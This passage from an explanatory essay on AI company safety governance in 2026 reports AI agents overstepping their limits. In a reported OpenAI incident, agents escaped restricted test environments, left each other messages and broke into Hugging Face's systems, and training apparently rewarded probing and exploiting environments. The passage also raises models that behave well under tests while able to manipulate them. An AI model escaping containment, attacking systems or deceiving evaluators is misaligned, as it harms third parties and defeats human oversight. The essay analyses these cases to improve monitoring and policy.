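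### Does the shape of the team matter?

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 consultancies at random, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, in flat networks or around a central hub. The scores depended on how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics, and the shape of the organisation made little difference. Adding even a few of these agents to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain for the client.

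An experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite, seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers added faulty agents to teams and found that hierarchies lost only 5.5% of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. When the agents could challenge each other and an extra agent inspected their messages, the teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. The two findings may be compatible, because a colleague can spot a planted mistake more easily than a missing constraint that nobody mentioned. Changing who reports to whom doesn't give anyone the job of looking for missing constraints.

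Shen and colleagues list among their contributions experiments in which simple review-based remedies failed to close the gap, but neither the main text nor the appendices report such an experiment. The conclusion leaves remedies, such as agents that monitor the others, to future work. The closest evidence comes from the software team's reviews, which let bad code through. But these reviews were already part of the original design, and the reviewers had no explicit instruction to look for ethical problems.

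The grading of the proposals suggests that checking plans for harm before they are accepted might help. The graders and the human raters read each plan as a whole, with a list of possible harms to look for, and both found the teams' plans much worse. Language models can evidently recognise the problem when asked to look for it. The consultancy had no step for such a check, and no agent that could send a plan back because of it. Nobody has shown here that adding this step would close the gap, and agents that had to get past a critic might learn to describe the same plan more carefully.

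Under a simple rule, the project manager would have run the news program on articles that people had already fact-checked and rejected it if more than 5% of its recommendations were false. This rule would have stopped both the team's program and the single agent's. Since no program could meet both targets, repeated rejections would have brought the conflict to a person, who could decide how many views to give up.

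The bank's plan is harder to test by counting. A rule against choosing customers by neighbourhood would stop this version, but the next plan might use shopping habits to find the same people. A person or agent with the authority to reject the plan would have to read it and ask what it would do to the borrowers.

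## Companies that build advanced AI

The simulated consultancy produced its plan for the bank because no agent had the job of turning such plans down. At companies that develop AI, the chief executive can turn a plan down, but chief executives have to consider investors and rivals, and they may be hurried or mistaken. Several companies have therefore written rules for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In 2026 these rules came under heavy pressure.

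### Limits written in advance

A threshold policy is a company's promise to apply stronger safeguards or stop if a model exceeds a written limit on a dangerous capability. The company names the capability, tests its models for it and compares the results with the limit. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

One of Anthropic's limits applies to models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A model above this limit needs filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft. The staff who apply the rule don't have to decide, days before a launch, whether commercial pressure justifies an exception, because somebody settled that earlier, when there was more time to think.

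Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters, which it began using in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because Anthropic had made the filters a condition of releasing the models.

The limits were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

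Anthropic responded by applying the safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the limit. This works for a modest safeguard, such as a filter, but is much harder to keep up when the safeguard is to stop work. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a limit on automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling this out takes assessments "more subjective than we would like", which makes it easier for a leader who wants to go ahead to conclude that a model is within the limit.

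The company that follows these rules also writes and revises them. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, and a company that publishes a three-day lapse is probably not hiding much larger ones. But an airline that misses an engine inspection can't respond by changing the inspection interval.

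### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, the policy also included what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* includes a passage from the original version accepting that this could mean temporarily pausing training.

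Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also argued that companies might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

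Two promises to delay remain, both about "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

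Suppose three companies are equally advanced, and Anthropic and one rival are careful while the third is not. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and one of its competitors is careless. Yet leaders would feel the most pressure to hurry in this situation, so a promise made in calmer times would have been most useful here. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that right, but a pause would then depend on its leaders deciding to make one.

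Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. People who follow the company disagreed about whether it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The essay accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself in a way it couldn't later undo. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that on more than a dozen occasions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also reports that some observers now consider all such company promises worthless.

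Such a promise still seems to have some value, because a company that withdraws it in public loses some trust, and its leaders presumably dislike that. But the promise can restrain them only as much as they dislike losing trust, and in February Anthropic's leaders decided that the change was worth that loss.

Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it grades itself. One goal was to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal in October, almost three months early. So a company can do the work a goal requires even when there is no penalty for missing it. It probably helped that this goal didn't require anyone to delay a product.

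### Why more rivals can mean less caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

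If the winner's safety level is 0.6, there is a 60% chance that all goes well and a 40% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.5. Overtaking is worth almost 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the follower cuts its safety. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to overtake. Overtaking would then be worth less than 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower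 has no reason to overtake. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.6 without being overtaken. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are then usually closer in capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in the model when capabilities range from 0 to 2. In the columns headed "unknown", no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

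| Teams | Enmity 0.5, unknown | Enmity 0.5, known | Enmity 1, unknown | Enmity 1, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% | 80% | 82% |

Knowing more about rivals' progress increases the danger, because a team that is slightly behind can see how little safety it would have to give up to win. This is a problem for proposals that AI companies publish exact measures of their progress.

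The result depends on strong assumptions: only the first team to finish matters, all safety work slows a team down, and nobody can punish a careless team or enforce an agreement. Real companies can share a market, and some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman make the point about sharing a market in an essay described in Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), where they favour competition in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. If they are right about the market, the model overstates the danger.

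Still, the model fits Anthropic's revised policy surprisingly well. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a large lead or if all its rivals are careful. In the model, too, a leader can act safely when its lead is large, and gives up safety as the others catch up.

### What OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, though nobody had told them to.

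OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, its staff noticed in May that agents were getting out of their restricted environment, and the staff blocked the route. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. The agents found other ways out during May and June. In early July they overloaded an internal service, partly by using it to leave each other messages, and it broke down. The leaders who dealt with the breakdown didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. Soon afterwards the agents broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the managers at Reagan National, who had rejected their controllers' warnings, these leaders apparently never received one.

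Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI fell short of sanity here, because the victim noticed the error first.

The investigation was more open than many companies would have allowed. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike took part and METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, wrote independent reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents objected on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place, as in the simulated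 consultancy.

The most promising change is a rule for responding to alarms, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated monitors watch what agents do with their tools, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an agent seems to have crossed an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In May the evaluation continued because nobody stopped it, but under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could justify continuing. A sailor's signal on a carrier works similarly. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that OpenAI monitors.

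OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and planned a central process for responding to incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar improvement at that company, where a serious signal now reaches someone on duty within minutes on any day of the week.

Outsiders still know much less about the people involved than about the agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly routine. OpenAI says the report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing, separately, how the company responds to such incidents. That review is important because better containment of the agents would not explain why a warning from May failed to reach the leaders who needed it in July.

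The problem also came back. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes an agent in training that exploited a gap in its internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot and caused users' images to leak. The Press Trust of India dates this incident to 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had got into government websites without permission, though the Associated Press places those incidents in the summer, so some may have happened before the safeguards. OpenAI responded in September with a much wider pause, so it had evidently learned to react more strongly, though not yet how to contain its agents.

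Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says that by the end of November, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also reported models that did unplanned or forbidden things during tests. ITPro credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the admissions from Anthropic and Meta. If so, one company's accident led others to share what they knew, even though no law enforcement agency or accident board was responsible for collecting the lessons.

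### Rule, incident or judgement

The companies' big decisions of 2026 had different causes, as far as we can tell from what the companies and journalists have reported.

| Decision | Reason given | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Rivals might not stop | Leaders' judgement |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Hugging Face incident and test results for Astra | An incident and a rule |
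| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Safety and security work | Incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Behaviour in internal tests | Test results and judgement |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | More time for safety work | Leaders' judgement |

The August pause is the best case for written limits. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* reports. "Critical" is a limit in OpenAI's own threshold policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended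 for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face incident and the limit as reasons for pausing. The two came within weeks of each other, so we can't know whether the limit alone would have been enough. The limit also didn't determine when to start again. OpenAI's leaders had to decide what evidence would be enough to resume, and the company later said the largest run resumed on 28 August.

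At the end of September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This seems more impressive than the pauses, since OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But there is no public sign that a written limit required this decision, so somebody probably had to look at the results and choose caution.

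Anthropic's delay was the clearest case of judgement, because the company had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

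It also adopted a fixed rule to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The aim is to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. Two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault, but the rule at least applies whether or not the leaders are worried at the time.

The table probably makes rules look weaker than they are, because newspapers report dramatic pauses, but hardly anyone reports that a company added a filter because its policy required one.

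OpenAI's leaders complain that a company that pauses alone bears the burden without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff in September about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. By 1 December there was still no joint pause, and Webtekno could not establish whether OpenAI's own pause had ended.

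### Breeding AI systems

The race model treats AI as something that a team either builds safely or doesn't. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will also shape the character of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine* before replying to it. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many versions and carry the features of the successful ones into the next.

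Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will hold between people and far more capable machines, so he expects the most selfish and dominant AI systems to spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Engineers deliberately change AI systems, replace whole designs at once and copy improvements between unrelated systems. This resembles domestication much more than evolution in the wild. A farmer who breeds only from his calmest bulls also runs a harsh competition, and he gets calmer bulls. Companies can likewise select for obedience, and a ruthless market may even push them to, because few customers want a disobedient product.

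The reply works only if the breeder notices the traits that matter. A farmer who selects dogs only for speed may get fast dogs that bite. OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have strengthened some of the behaviour behind the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, but the training rewarded a proxy for what they wanted, as universities do when they count papers.

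The agents broke rules to finish a task, not to survive or multiply, so their behaviour doesn't confirm Hendrycks's prediction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, and they don't claim that domestication is safe in all conditions.

Companies that build AI are under selection, as their models are. Alchian argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive. If selecting models carefully delays their release, the careful company may shrink, and a less careful one may decide what most AI systems are like. Whether this happens depends on what employees, customers, investors and governments reward.

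### Who rewards caution?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that employees already reward responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks that even the highest safety standards in this race are far too low.

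Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay at first. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. But the shares may have risen for other reasons, and investors may react differently to a year-long delay.

Outside reviewers could make a company's caution easier to believe. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic must use them only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. In February none of its models met that condition. Version 3.2 also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold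 the company to its mission, request a review and approve the reviewer.

Even an independent reviewer can check the wrong thing. About once a year, Anthropic also pays for a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. The FAA's reviews of close encounters near Reagan National were similarly narrow.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, should find it easier to see what is going wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they are getting full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that neither audits nor tests will have "teeth". An evaluator who finds a serious fault can write about it, but the chief executive still decides whether to stop the work unless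 somebody gives the evaluator that power.

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty but risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its own policy alongside it, which suggests that a company can comply without changing much. Constantin reports that European rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face incident and never meant to release. Amodei wants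 a law that would require outside testing, as well as risk assessments for models used only inside a company.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day is vaguer. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. They suggest starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and Altman and Brockman don't say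 who would enforce the limits.

Liability differs in that nobody has to write the right test in advance. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. This should work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $1.3 trillion, about Anthropic's value at the end of November, can't lose more than that, so its shareholders' expected loss is only $1.3 billion, or 1.3% of the expected harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability must supplement regulation rather than replace it.

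### Rules, leaders and errors that nobody can repeat

One could conclude that the character of the leaders matters most. Amodei writes that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The year's events give him some support, since leaders rewrote a rule that would have constrained them and also chose a delay that no rule required. A threshold policy would not have helped much if the chief executive had been determined to read every ambiguous test as a pass.

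The opposite view is that relying on good leaders is a mistake, because nobody can check beforehand that they will notice the danger. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei expects to realise in time that AI has become unsafe, and then to stop. A chief executive may also be ill, newly appointed or facing bankruptcy when the decision has to be made. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

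The second view seems stronger where a rule can make stopping the default. People still need judgement to apply OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but they have to use that judgement to justify continuing, so a tired or hurried team that can't decide will stop. Threshold policies would benefit a good deal from the same default. A company that couldn't show that a model was below a limit would have to wait, and someone whose pay didn't depend on the launch would have to agree before it went ahead. The company would still need wise people to choose the limit and to notice dangers that no limit covers.

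Most organisations can learn from experience whether they have the balance right. Hospitals count infections and change their routines, and OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. This works because somebody is still there to learn and can act differently next time, which would not be true after an irreversible catastrophe.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was near Reagan National. It is even weaker if the catastrophe would kill everyone who could learn from it, because anyone able to look back would see a clean record however high the risk was.

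Smaller accidents can give companies some of the experience they would otherwise get only from a disaster. OpenAI called the July incident a warning shot, and Hugging Face was able to replace its credentials and repair its systems. But a small accident prepares a company only for large ones with similar causes. According to Anthropic's policy, future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model behaved well until it had the chance to do lasting harm, there would be no warning shot, and its developers would have to decide to hold it back while every test result looked good.
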